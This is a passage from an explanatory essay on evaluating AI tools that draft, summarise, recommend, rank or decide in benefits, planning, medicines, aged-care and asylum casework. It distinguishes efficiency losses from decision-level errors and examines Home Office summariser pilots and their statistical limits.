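# Evaluating AI systems that influence approvals, recommendations and the allocation of resources

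## What AI does in a decision, from drafting to deciding

Public bodies and companies decide who gets a benefit, which medicines may be sold, what someone may build and whom to interview for a job. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) at some point between receiving an application and answering it. Early on, they used large language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, to write letters or shorten long documents. Some organisations have since gone further and use AI to propose an outcome for a case, rank people for help when there isn't enough for everyone, or decide a case with no person involved.

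Evaluating an AI tool means finding out whether decisions are better or worse with it than without it. The amount of work this takes depends on what the tool does, because an error in a draft letter mostly wastes someone's time, but an applicant can lose a benefit through a faulty refusal.

### A benefits office

The terms are easier to define with an example, an invented office that receives 10,000 applications a year. Of these, 6,000 come from people who are eligible under the rules and 4,000 from people who are not. The office's caseworkers decide all of them without AI and get 400 wrong. "Caseworker" here means anyone who decides a case or reviews a tool's output, including a planning officer, a recruiter or a doctor choosing whom to admit.

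Each of the 10,000 is an approval decision, in which a caseworker judges an application against a rule or standard and says yes or no. The applicants do not compete with one another, so approving one does not change another's chances.

A caseworker can refuse one of the 6,000 eligible people, which is a wrongful denial, or accept one of the 4,000 ineligible people, which is a wrongful approval. The figure of 400 errors combines the two. If all 400 were wrongful denials, the office would be turning away one in fifteen eligible people. If they were all wrongful approvals, it would be paying one in ten ineligible applicants. The overall error rate would be 4 per cent in both cases, but wrongful denials harm eligible applicants, while wrongful approvals cost public money.

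The example also assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every case. Real offices rarely do.

Suppose the office also runs an emergency grant fund that is too small for everyone who qualifies. Deciding who gets a grant is an allocation, a decision about who receives a limited resource, where giving to one person leaves less for others. A person can meet every condition for a grant and still rightly go without, because others needed it more. So while a colleague could check an approval by looking at one file, a caseworker checking an allocation has to compare the people who got a grant with the people who did not.

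### Five roles for a tool

A tool can enter the office's work at five points.

**Drafting.** The tool writes text, such as the letter that tells an applicant the result. The caseworker has already decided the case and edits the letter before sending it.

**Summarising.** An application may include eighty pages of payslips, tenancy papers and medical letters. The tool summarises them in one page, and the caseworker may form a judgement from that page without opening the file. The summary doesn't recommend an outcome, but if it omits something, the caseworker may never find out.

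**Recommending.** A recommendation proposes a specific outcome for a specific case, such as "Refuse, income above the limit." A person, such as a caseworker, may accept or reject it.

**Ranking.** For the emergency fund, the tool gives each applicant a score or lists applicants in order of need. A caseworker or manager pays grants from the top down until the money runs out. Everyone ranked lower is refused, even though the tool doesn't recommend refusing anyone. The person paying the grants may see only names and scores.

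**Deciding alone.** The tool makes the decision, and the office's payment and mailing systems carry it out. A person looks at the case only if the applicant complains or an auditor happens to pick it.

These roles describe how a system is used, so the same language model could draft letters for one team and recommend refusals for another. The official label does not always match the use. A summary that ends "the applicant does not appear to meet the residence condition" is close to a recommendation, and a "recommendation" that caseworkers have no power to overrule is a decision. Evaluators can usually identify the role by asking what happens to the case if the caseworker does nothing, and whether the caseworker could change the result.

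Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) offer a finer division in *Who Does What?*. They reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with the help of language models and sorted the arrangements into 17 recurring patterns. They left out systems meant to bypass human review, so their scheme doesn't cover AI that decides alone. They also compared patterns on real-world clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of pattern can change both the model's output and the final decision. If this holds outside medicine, an office that has tested a tool as a summariser knows rather little about how well it will work as a recommender.

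### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a test with a stated question, a comparison and a standard for passing. If any of these is missing, the result is hard to use.

Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 applications a year and its caseworkers decide 400 of them wrongly. A supplier offers the office a tool whose recommendations are right 95 per cent of the time. If the caseworkers followed every recommendation, the office would make 500 wrong decisions a year. In practice, they would overrule some. They might catch most of the tool's mistakes and make fewer errors than before, or they might catch few and also overrule some of its correct recommendations. The office cannot predict which from the 95 per cent figure, because it measures the accuracy of the tool alone rather than the accuracy of decisions caseworkers make with it.

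A usable question would be whether caseworkers decide fewer cases wrongly when they see the tool's recommendation than when they do not. The office would then compare their decisions with those caseworkers make without the tool on a similar set of cases. The standard might be no more than 350 wrong decisions per 10,000, with no increase in wrongful denials. The second condition is needed because a tool could reduce the total while leading to more denials of eligible people, if it prevented enough wrongful approvals. The office has to set the standard before it sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find some standard that the tool has met.

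Chappidi and colleagues point out that most evaluations of language models use question-and-answer tasks, which can measure an isolated skill but miss the long exchanges and working routines in which people use the models. If the tool scored well on a test of benefits law, the office would know that it has a necessary skill, but would still have to find out what caseworkers do with its output.

*Purpose and expected benefits*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, requires agencies planning to use AI to describe their problem without mentioning AI, outline solutions that don't use AI, and state benefits that they can measure once the tool is running. The agency notes that the alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. Comparing an AI tool with these alternatives is a tougher test than comparing it with caseworkers alone. If the AI tool cut the benefits office's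 wrong decisions from 400 to 350, and a clearer application form cut them to 320, the tool would be an improvement on the old way of working but less effective than the form.

The Digital Transformation Agency also distinguishes a system's "end users", who operate it or interpret its outputs, from its "decision subjects", the people it makes predictions or recommendations about. In the benefits office, the caseworkers are the end users and the applicants are the decision subjects. A survey showing that caseworkers are happy with the tool leaves out the applicants, and an applicant who was wrongly denied benefits may not know there was a mistake to report.

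### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced an AI tool called Elsa in 2025. HealthDay's *FDA plans to use AI to speed up drug and food safety* reports that Elsa helps staff review safety data, summarise reports and flag which drug or food facilities need inspection. Most of that is summarising. Flagging facilities is closer to ranking, because inspectors have time to visit only some of them. Some FDA staff said that Elsa often gave wrong answers and that they had to double-check its output.

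Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), already takes other countries' approvals into account so that drug makers need not repeat trials. The Australian Government's *Whole-of-Government Regulatory Reform Agenda* (2026), one of the May 2026 federal budget papers, says the TGA is "incorporating AI to evaluate the suitability" of medicines that a comparable overseas regulator has approved. ("Evaluate" here means assessing the medicine, not testing the AI.) The government expects this to save companies up to A$1.7 billion over five years.

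A verdict on whether a medicine is suitable would be a recommendation, but it is far from clear that the tool will produce one. It might give an assessor a proposed answer or only set two regulators' requirements side by side. In *AI to Power Medicines Approvals but Humans Will Still Call the Shots*, a report for Australia's ABC News, Wilson (2026) notes that the budget gave only a broad outline of AI's exact role and its safeguards. He thinks the government is using AI for the paperwork around decisions and is not delegating the decisions.

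The federal environment department is piloting a tool that helps "proponents", the developers and others who apply for environmental approval, find their way through complex laws and documents. The pilot is part of a A$105.9 million package for data and systems. The tool supports applicants rather than decision-makers, and its role is closer to summarising than to recommending. That is a more modest role than headlines about AI and housing approvals suggest. The Department of Veterans' Affairs is trialling an optional tool that also summarises, by pulling information out of large claims documents.

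Similar care is needed with Wilson's description of the budget as full of ways to use AI to save A$10.2 billion in regulatory costs. In the table of savings in the Australian Government's budget overview, *Resilience and reform* (2026), only the line for medicines, at A$340 million a year, mentions AI. AI may contribute to other lines, such as the A$3 billion from faster environmental assessments, but those savings come from a wider set of reforms.

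English planning is a plainer case of AI recommending a decision. Councils there receive roughly 350,000 planning applications a year and have a statutory target of eight weeks for small household ones, according to O'Malley's *Here's how the government is using AI to speed up the planning*. Several councils were to try the Augmented Planning Decision Tool, a Google-built system that reviews an application and proposes approval or refusal before an officer signs off. For complicated applications, it would give officials a structured guide instead of a single answer. This account of the tool comes from AI Directory's *English councils trial Google AI tool planning decisions*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the project, so the details may be wrong.

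A small pilot in South Australia comes closer to automatic checking. Applicants for certain dwellings submit digital drawings, and a system assesses them against set criteria, according to ANU Policy Brief's *Those pushing AI as a quick fix to Australia’s housing crisis are* (first published in September 2025).

Most of these were plans or pilots, but the Australian government had already made its Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care in November 2025. Human assessors visit older people and record information about them, and the tool then classifies each person for a level of funding. iTnews reported in July 2026, in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were classified for less support, and that the assessors could not override the result. People took part at every other stage, but the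 tool alone decided the funding level. Its role is the same whether it runs on a language model or a fixed scoring formula.

A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's classifications. This figure doesn't show how many classifications were wrong, because some requests may have concerned correct ones and some people with wrong ones may never have asked for a review. The Senate has passed a bill requiring such tools to "support, not replace" the judgement of assessors, though the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported. By contrast, a government bill on disability support would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include the exercise of discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

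### What officials say stays with people

Outside aged care and disability support, officials have mostly promised that a person will decide, though some promises are firmer than others. Australia's environment department made the firmest, telling Wilson that decisions on projects will "always be made by assessment officers, not by AI". New South Wales, where 16 councils were trialling AI tools in 2025, requires a person to make the final decision, according to *NSW takes the lead on adoption of Artificial Intelligence in planning*, a release from the state's planning minister, Paul Scully MP. The British housing ministry, which is developing its own planning prototype, uses looser wording. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (June 2026), it promises that a human planning officer "will always be involved in the decision-making process", which leaves room for the officer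 to be involved without making the decision.

Even the firmest promise covers only who makes the final decision. Ehsan Nabavi, of the Australian National University, has argued that AI "shapes what gets seen and what gets ignored" at earlier stages of an assessment, often in ways that are hard to notice. The benefits office could truthfully announce that a caseworker makes every final decision whether its caseworkers read all 10,000 files or read only the tool's summaries and agreed with whatever it recommended.

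## Efficiency losses and decision-level errors

An efficiency loss is a fault in a tool's output that makes the organisation using the tool spend extra time or money, or redo work, but leaves the outcome of the case unchanged, for example because a caseworker catches the fault first. A decision-level error is a fault that changes the decision, so that someone gets an outcome they should not have got.

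Efficiency losses and decision-level errors differ in their effect on the case. If a tool in the benefits office produces a garbled refusal letter and the caseworker rewrites it, the office loses half an hour. If the tool wrongly recommends refusal and the caseworker reads the file and overrules it, that is also an efficiency loss, because the applicant gets the right answer and the office loses the time spent checking. The same recommendation becomes a decision-level error if the caseworker accepts it. To classify a fault, an evaluator therefore needs to know what the office decided and what it should have decided, as well as what the tool produced.

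The British Home Office already grades its caseworkers' asylum decisions in a similar way. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes a scheme in which a minor error "would not affect the outcome of the decision", while after a critical error the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon". Home Office checkers sampled about 3,000 decisions in the year to October 2025 and judged 54 per cent satisfactory, 40 per cent unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 6 per cent unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome.

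The 6 per cent may be too low. An immigration newsletter, *A quick one from me on the stats*, calls it unrealistically generous, because 39 per cent of the asylum appeals decided between July and September 2025 succeeded. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the tribunal sees only contested refusals. But the 40 per cent includes decisions with serious errors whose outcome a checker thought "probably correct", and some of those outcomes may have been wrong.

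### Five points of comparison

| | Efficiency loss | Decision-level error |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The organisation using the tool | Applicants or the public |
| Can the person who meets the fault see it? | Usually | Often not |
| Is it reversible? | Usually, with more work | Sometimes, and often late |
| Do errors cancel out? | Time saved on one case offsets time lost on another | No, and they may fall repeatedly on one group |
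| Does an average describe the harm? | Fairly well | Poorly |

The first point affects how hard an organisation looks for faults. The benefits office has a strong reason to fix a tool that wastes its staff's time, but a wrongful denial costs the applicant money and, at first, saves the office some. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, says that the person who later bears the loss from an uncaught error is "often someone else".

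Efficiency losses are easier to notice than decision-level errors. A caseworker can see that a draft is unusable, but a wrongly refused applicant gets an ordinary refusal letter and may believe it. American health insurance gives some idea of how rarely people contest refusals. Insurers there often require prior authorisation, which means that they must agree to a treatment before they will cover it. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal Medicare scheme, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Of those appeals, 80.7 per cent succeeded at least partly.

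A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked documents. People probably also appeal the refusals they have the best chance of overturning. But these figures don't show how many of the other 88.5 per cent were wrong, and an insurer that counted only successful appeals would miss all of those errors.

Wrongful approvals can be even harder to detect, because the person who gains has no reason to complain. Tuckett reports that a Home Office team reviewed 47 grants of asylum in August and September 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision and were likely to be incorrect. This was one small review, but appeals would not have revealed those errors.

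Even if the benefits office corrects a refusal after six months and pays the arrears, it cannot restore a tenancy that the applicant lost in the meantime.

Twenty minutes saved by one caseworker can make up for twenty minutes lost by another, but wrong decisions don't cancel out in this way. Paying an ineligible person does not help an eligible person whom the office refused. Wrong decisions may also be concentrated in one group. For example, a tool that mistakes two weeks' pay for one week's will overstate the income of everyone paid fortnightly. Caseworkers misread payslips too, but a whole office is less likely to misread them in the same way.

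An average error rate can mislead when errors cluster in one group. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the error rate is 5 per cent whether the errors are scattered among all applicants or fall on half of the 1,000 applicants who are paid fortnightly. Average times can also mislead, though less seriously, for instance when one team does most of the rework.

### The same fault rate in two tools

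Suppose a drafting tool saves the benefits office 20 minutes in 95 per cent of its 10,000 cases a year. In the other 5 per cent the draft is unusable, and the caseworker spends 30 minutes more than they would without the tool. The office saves 9,500 × 20 minutes, about 3,170 hours, and loses 500 × 30 minutes, or 250 hours, for a net saving of about 2,900 hours. That figure includes the time lost to all 500 faults, so the tool is worth having unless it is very expensive.

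The supplier's recommending tool has the same fault rate, 5 per cent, so 500 of its 10,000 recommendations a year are wrong. Suppose each recommendation saves 20 minutes if the caseworker accepts it and adds 30 minutes if the caseworker investigates and overrules it. If caseworkers accepted all 10,000, the office's time ledger would show a saving of about 3,330 hours and no loss from the 500 wrong recommendations. If they caught 300 of the 500, the ledger would show a saving of about 3,080 hours. The office would seem 250 hours worse off only because its caseworkers had prevented 300 wrong decisions.

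Lijo makes the same point with two imaginary analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more efficient if only time is measured, but passes the two wrong figures on to someone else.

### What this means for testing

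Most published trials of office AI tools measure efficiency. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text, with 3,549 staff. It surveyed users and a comparison group of non-users and estimated that the tool saved 19 minutes a day. Users also reported higher job satisfaction and better-quality work.

Staff reported all of these themselves, and managers and colleagues had often chosen who got the tool, so keen users may have inflated the results. The department acknowledges both problems. Its trial also covered only central office staff, not those in jobcentres. The results are reasonable evidence about office work, but they don't show whether a similar tool would help or harm benefit claimants.

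Even efficiency needs careful evaluation. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial to measure use, time savings, satisfaction and the accuracy of outputs (Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Most users saved time, but the evaluation found no evidence that the tool improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Staff sometimes used the tool for tasks they took on only because they had it.

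*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, found that councils usually describe the savings in hours. They give little attention to complaints, appeals, near misses or checks for disparities between groups, where decision-level errors might show up.

Time savings can come with more errors, which a study that measures only time would miss. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo re-analysed, management consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent reached the correct answer. Those with AI and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, 30 per cent less, and 60 per cent were correct.

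Scores for text quality can also favour the less accurate tool. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested tools that recommend whether a university should step in to help a student. Averaged over four points in the course, one tool's recommendations matched his reference rule 65 per cent of the time and another's matched it 56 per cent. An automated judge of their written advice scored the second tool higher, at 0.82 against 0.74. Eight weeks into the course, both tools recommended action for roughly 30 percentage points more students than the rule did, so many of their errors were recommendations to step in when the rule did not.

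Atkinson works for a company and compared these tools with his own design. He also wrote the rule that defined a correct answer, and some of his figures differ between tables. His exact numbers deserve little weight, but the ranking of the two tools reverses in both sets of scores he gives.

These results support an argument that a tool with influence needs different evidence, and that more of the usual evidence won't do. Influence here means how much the tool's output changes decisions, compared with deciding the same cases without it. The argument runs as follows:

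1. A tool with influence can cause wrong decisions, and people outside the office bear much of the cost.
2. Time logs measure how long the work takes, staff surveys measure what staff think of the tool, and text scores measure the writing.
3. A wrong recommendation can be as quick to accept, as welcome to staff and as well written as a correct one.
4. These measures can therefore give the same result for a tool that causes 50 wrong decisions and a tool that causes 500.
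5. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of time saved, but it still won't tell the two tools apart.
6. To tell them apart, the office has to establish the correct outcome for a sample of cases and compare it with what caseworkers decide with and without the tool.

The third premise is the weakest, because staff do notice some errors. FDA employees complained about wrong answers from Elsa, and a survey would record such complaints. But a caseworker who notices a wrong recommendation can overrule it, so the errors most likely to change decisions are the ones nobody notices, and those won't appear in a survey or a time log.

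### Cases that strain the definitions

When waiting does harm that a later approval cannot repair, it makes more sense to treat the timing as part of the decision and the delay as a decision-level error. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher's transcription tool freezes for four minutes, and the dispatcher then sends the same ambulance to the same address as they would have without the freeze. Under a literal reading, this is an efficiency loss because the decision hasn't changed, but the patient should have had an ambulance at once and got one four minutes late.

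American insurance rules set shorter deadlines for urgent cases. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days to answer a standard request, but 72 hours if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. An evaluator could set a time limit for each type of case and count any later decision as wrong. Average waiting times would not be an adequate substitute. The median answer took about a day, yet 24 per cent of insured adults in a 2025 poll said that their insurer had delayed their care in the previous two years.

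An asylum backlog is harder to classify, because rushed decisions can lengthen the wait. The Home Office cut the number of cases awaiting a first decision from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, while the queue for appeals grew. More decisions would produce more appeals even if the quality of the decisions stayed the same. But The Sunday Post reported that Neal, an earlier chief inspector, had warned that poor refusals could also "further prolong the length of time a claimant's life is put on hold". The Home Office should measure the time until a final outcome, because a tool that shortened the wait for a first decision could still lengthen the whole process.

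A wrongful approval can harm an applicant who later has to repay the money. Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone, has a weekly earnings limit. Carers who went over it often kept receiving the benefit for months or years. Some had earned only a pound or two too much, and the government later asked them to repay hundreds or thousands of pounds, according to MoneySavingExpert's *Carer's Allowance* (2025).

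Some of the debts may have been mistakes. A minister said in UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026) that from April 2015 to September 2025, the department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not match the law. The error was in written guidance rather than software, but it applied specifically to carers whose earnings varied.

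The department now expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. It has set aside £75 million for this over three financial years but may no longer hold records for some older cases. The exercise leaves many people out. More than 86,000 carers in England and Wales had an outstanding earnings-related debt in February 2025, according to Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026). The lesson for evaluators is to follow approved cases long enough to see whether the office asks for the money back.

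A benefits office refuses an eligible person, and its drafting tool puts the wrong appeal deadline in the letter. The caseworker doesn't notice, the applicant appeals too late, and the refusal stands. This is a decision-level error because the tool's mistake kept a wrong outcome in place, even though the tool had no part in the original decision. If the caseworker had corrected the date before sending the letter, the mistake would have been an efficiency loss of about a minute.

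Losing the chance to appeal can matter a great deal, because many appeals succeed. KFF reports that in 2025, between 43 and 67 per cent of appeals against standard prior authorisation refusals succeeded, depending on the type of insurance. An office testing a drafting tool should therefore check the dates, reasons and appeal instructions in the letters it sends, as well as measure how long editing takes. It also needs to know which tools its staff are using. Tuckett reports that inspectors found evidence of inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for that work.

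A drafting tool can lead to wrong decisions even if no faulty draft is sent out. Suppose a manager hears that the tool saves 20 minutes per case and so allows 20 minutes less for every case. Caseworkers then have enough time for 9,500 cases but are 50 minutes short on each of the other 500. They have to make up about 420 hours, and the easiest way may be to read files less closely.

Each promotion cuts the time an American patent examiner gets for an application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, according to *Wasserman Responses to Questions for the Record*. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions. As they were promoted, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Promotions change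 more than time limits, so the lost hours may not explain the whole effect.

The Home Office introduced a two-hour format for asylum interviews in 2023. Inspectors later found files in which officers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7 per cent of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2.1 per cent at the time of a 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. Hurrying had reduced the quality of interviews and lost the office time, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the increase, because the Home Office had also recruited quickly and shortened its training.

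The same pressure can weaken quality checks. In *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration wrote that the Home Office had "sacrificed" routine checks on interviews and decisions "for increased productivity". An office that cuts checks to work faster may make more errors while detecting fewer of them.

Strictly, the definitions don't cover this case, because the tool may have no fault. The office has used it to justify a workload that causes errors. An evaluation should test the tool with the staffing and targets the office intends to use, since a trial with generous time limits won't reveal the problem.

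### The objection that money can measure both

An economist might object that efficiency losses and decision-level errors differ only in size. Governments price lost time, injuries and deaths when they choose between projects. The benefits office could likewise put a price on each wrong decision, subtract the total from the value of the hours saved, and adopt the tool if the result is positive. Even if the office doesn't name a price, its decision to adopt or reject the tool implies one.

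Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is a good way to do this without first putting a value on each error. It is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra uncaught errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, its break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if a typical error takes less time than that to fix. For the consultants, the figure is about 47 minutes, so AI was worth using on their task only if a client could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. Health economists use a similar ratio to compare the cost of treatments with their benefits.

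The benefits office can do the same calculation. If its caseworkers accept every recommendation, they save 200,000 minutes but make 500 wrong decisions instead of the 400 they made without AI. They therefore save 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, for each extra wrong decision. Managers could usefully debate whether avoiding a wrong decision is worth more than that. But they need both error counts to do the calculation, and time logs and satisfaction surveys don't contain them. So even someone who wants to measure time and errors on one scale needs separate evidence about errors.

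The single figure also omits information the office should have. An increase of 100 wrong decisions could consist of 300 more wrongful denials and 200 fewer wrongful approvals, which have different consequences. The office keeps the time it saves, while applicants bear much of the harm, and a positive total doesn't compensate them. The same sum can also matter more to one applicant than to another. The Centre for Care's *Carer's Allowance overpayments inquiry* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of Carer's Allowance claimants are in poverty, and a £1,000 debt will hurt most of them more than it would hurt someone with savings.

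The economist is right that the office must eventually weigh time against errors, and a price can help it choose between two tools that both keep wrongful denials within an acceptable limit. A price is much less useful for setting that limit, because the office would have to decide how many hours of staff time justify refusing a person who qualifies, and that person would be the one to lose the benefit.

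## When a summary shapes the decision

A summary can lead to a wrong decision without recommending anything. Suppose a woman applies to the benefits office with an eighty-page file, and the caseworker works mainly from the tool's one-page summary. Her pay was above the income limit until her overtime ended in March, which her employer confirms in a letter on page 61. If the summary gives her income for the past year and leaves out the letter, the caseworker will probably refuse her, even though every figure in the summary is correct.

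Omission is only one way a summary can change an outcome. The summary might mention the letter but spend six lines on her earlier pay and half a line on the change, so that the caseworker gives the earlier pay more weight. Its wording can be too soft, as when a doctor's "cannot climb stairs" becomes "has some mobility difficulties". It can also add certainty, turning a neighbour's guess that a partner "might be" living with her into a statement that he is. Even a fair summary can affect the decision if the caseworker reads it before the file, because they then start the file with an opinion already half formed.

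The caseworker can't spot most of these faults from the summary alone. They would have to compare it with the file, which uses up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. In 2024, the British Home Office tried to find out whether a neutral summary influences decisions in practice, which is a separate question from whether the law treats it as doing so.

### The Home Office pilots

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools meant to reduce reading time. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about an applicant's country by finding and summarising the department's policy notes.

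The department piloted the case summariser in two eight-week phases, in May and June and then in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. All came from two units that the department chose because they were available. The users logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These times come from the caseworkers' own logs. Some users said in interviews that they had saved very little time, because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

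Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 of the 60 first-phase users answered a survey about the remaining summaries, and 23 per cent of them said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Ministers and campaigners have both cited that figure, which represents about six people. In the same survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 42 per cent said it gave them the right amount of information. Only six people replied after the second phase, and the department left their answers out.

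The department spot-checked some decisions from each group (a "dip-sample") to see whether decisions had got worse. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the checkers did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. The department wrote in its findings that this suggested no effect on quality in either direction, but in its conclusion it wrote that the tool "did not impact on decision quality". This is the kind of added certainty described above, and it can happen without AI.

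Eleven interviews after the second phase tested for over-reliance. None of the interviewees felt the summaries had influenced their decisions. They thought the summaries could not do so, because caseworkers still carried out every stage of the usual process.

The policy-search pilot ran in two other units from October to December 2024. Its 50 users logged 270 cases, and a comparison group of 30 logged 214. Users saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. More users answered the survey this time, 39 out of 50, and 79 per cent of respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately. The department again used a dip-sample to check quality and interviews to check for over-reliance, and again found no problem.

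### What the pilots could not detect

A result of "no difference" is reassuring only if the test would probably have found a harmful difference. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip-sample, so suppose, generously, that the checkers examined every logged case in the summariser pilot. Assume also that 10 per cent of decisions are normally faulty.

By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm no more than one time in twenty and find a real difference four times in five. To meet it, the real difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. If 10 per cent of the comparison group's decisions and 20 per cent of the users' decisions were faulty, the standard error would be

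√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 95 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 334) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a little over 10 points. The department could therefore have reliably detected harm only if the summariser had roughly doubled the number of faulty decisions.

The main weakness is the small comparison group. Even if the users had logged an unlimited number of cases, the 95 comparison cases would have kept the smallest detectable rise at almost 9 points. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, the department would need

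2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

cases in each group. A rise of that size would add 1,000 faulty decisions for every 50,000 the department makes.

The answer doesn't depend much on the assumed normal rate of 10 per cent. Tuckett reports that 6 per cent of outcomes were wrong. If that were the normal rate, the pilot could have detected a rise of about 9 points, to 15 per cent.

The pilot was probably less sensitive than this. A dip-sample covers only some cases, and if the checkers had looked at 50 decisions from each group, the fault rate would have had to rise by about 22 points to be detected. The calculation also treats every case as independent, but the comparison cases came from only 15 caseworkers in each phase, so one unusually careful or careless person could have shifted the group's results.

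None of this shows that the summariser made decisions worse. The pilot results are compatible with a small improvement, no effect or a rise in errors large enough to harm hundreds of people a year. Checking 7,600 decisions would be a big job for a department whose checkers sampled about 3,000 in a year. The department could answer part of the question with a smaller experiment that gives caseworkers the same transcript with either a sound summary or one that omits a decisive fact, then compares their decisions.

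### A screened pilot and an unscreened rollout

Because the specialists checked the summaries, caseworkers in the pilot never used the ones known to be worst. The pilot therefore tested the summariser together with a team that removed its bad output. In a rollout without that team, caseworkers would receive everything the summariser produces.

The difference could easily matter. Out of 1,000 summaries, the specialists would remove 90 that were inaccurate or incomplete. Without the specialists, caseworkers would open those 90. If one in five led to a wrong decision, there would be 18 extra wrong decisions per 1,000, an increase of 1.8 percentage points. The pilot could not have revealed any of these errors, because the specialists had removed the faulty summaries. The 23-minute saving in caseworkers' time also leaves out the time specialists spent checking.

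Removing the 9 per cent may also have made the comparison unfair. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that nobody outside the department knows how the failures were spread across nationalities, languages and levels of complexity. If long or confusing interviews produced more bad summaries, the cases where caseworkers used the tool were easier than average, while the comparison group kept its difficult cases. This would have made the summariser look faster and safer than it was.

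Accounts differ on when the summariser was rolled out. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* gave the date as January 2026, which was the plan at the time. But on 20 April, Home Office minister Norris (2026) said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the department had not yet rolled it out. On 28 April, Norris said in one answer that it had become operational on 27 April and in another that it was "not yet fully operational". Most likely, the rollout began on 27 April and one answer was slightly out of date. The policy-search tool had been available to all asylum caseworkers since July 2025, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026.

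Specialists no longer check every summary. They sampled 203 between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed a first assessment, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the number of failures as 45. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30.

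If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first stage would probably be between 17 and 28 per cent, well above the pilot's 9 per cent. But Open Rights Group says it doesn't know exactly how the specialists decided what counted as a failure. They may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot's checkers, or the summaries may have got worse when the tool was used on a wider range of cases. The figures also don't show how many of the failed summaries had a fault that could change a decision.

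Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 70,000 cases processed in those months. The 70,000 figure looks high beside the October 2025 backlog of about 58,500 cases, so the share checked may have been somewhat larger, but it was still far too small to work as a screen. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing the policy-search tool, but by August another minister had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to EIN.

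The group also questions the promised efficiency. It found that the department made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Saving 23 minutes on one task therefore need not make the whole system faster, although the summariser may not have caused the slowdown, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases could also have changed.

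### The department's position and the legal case against it

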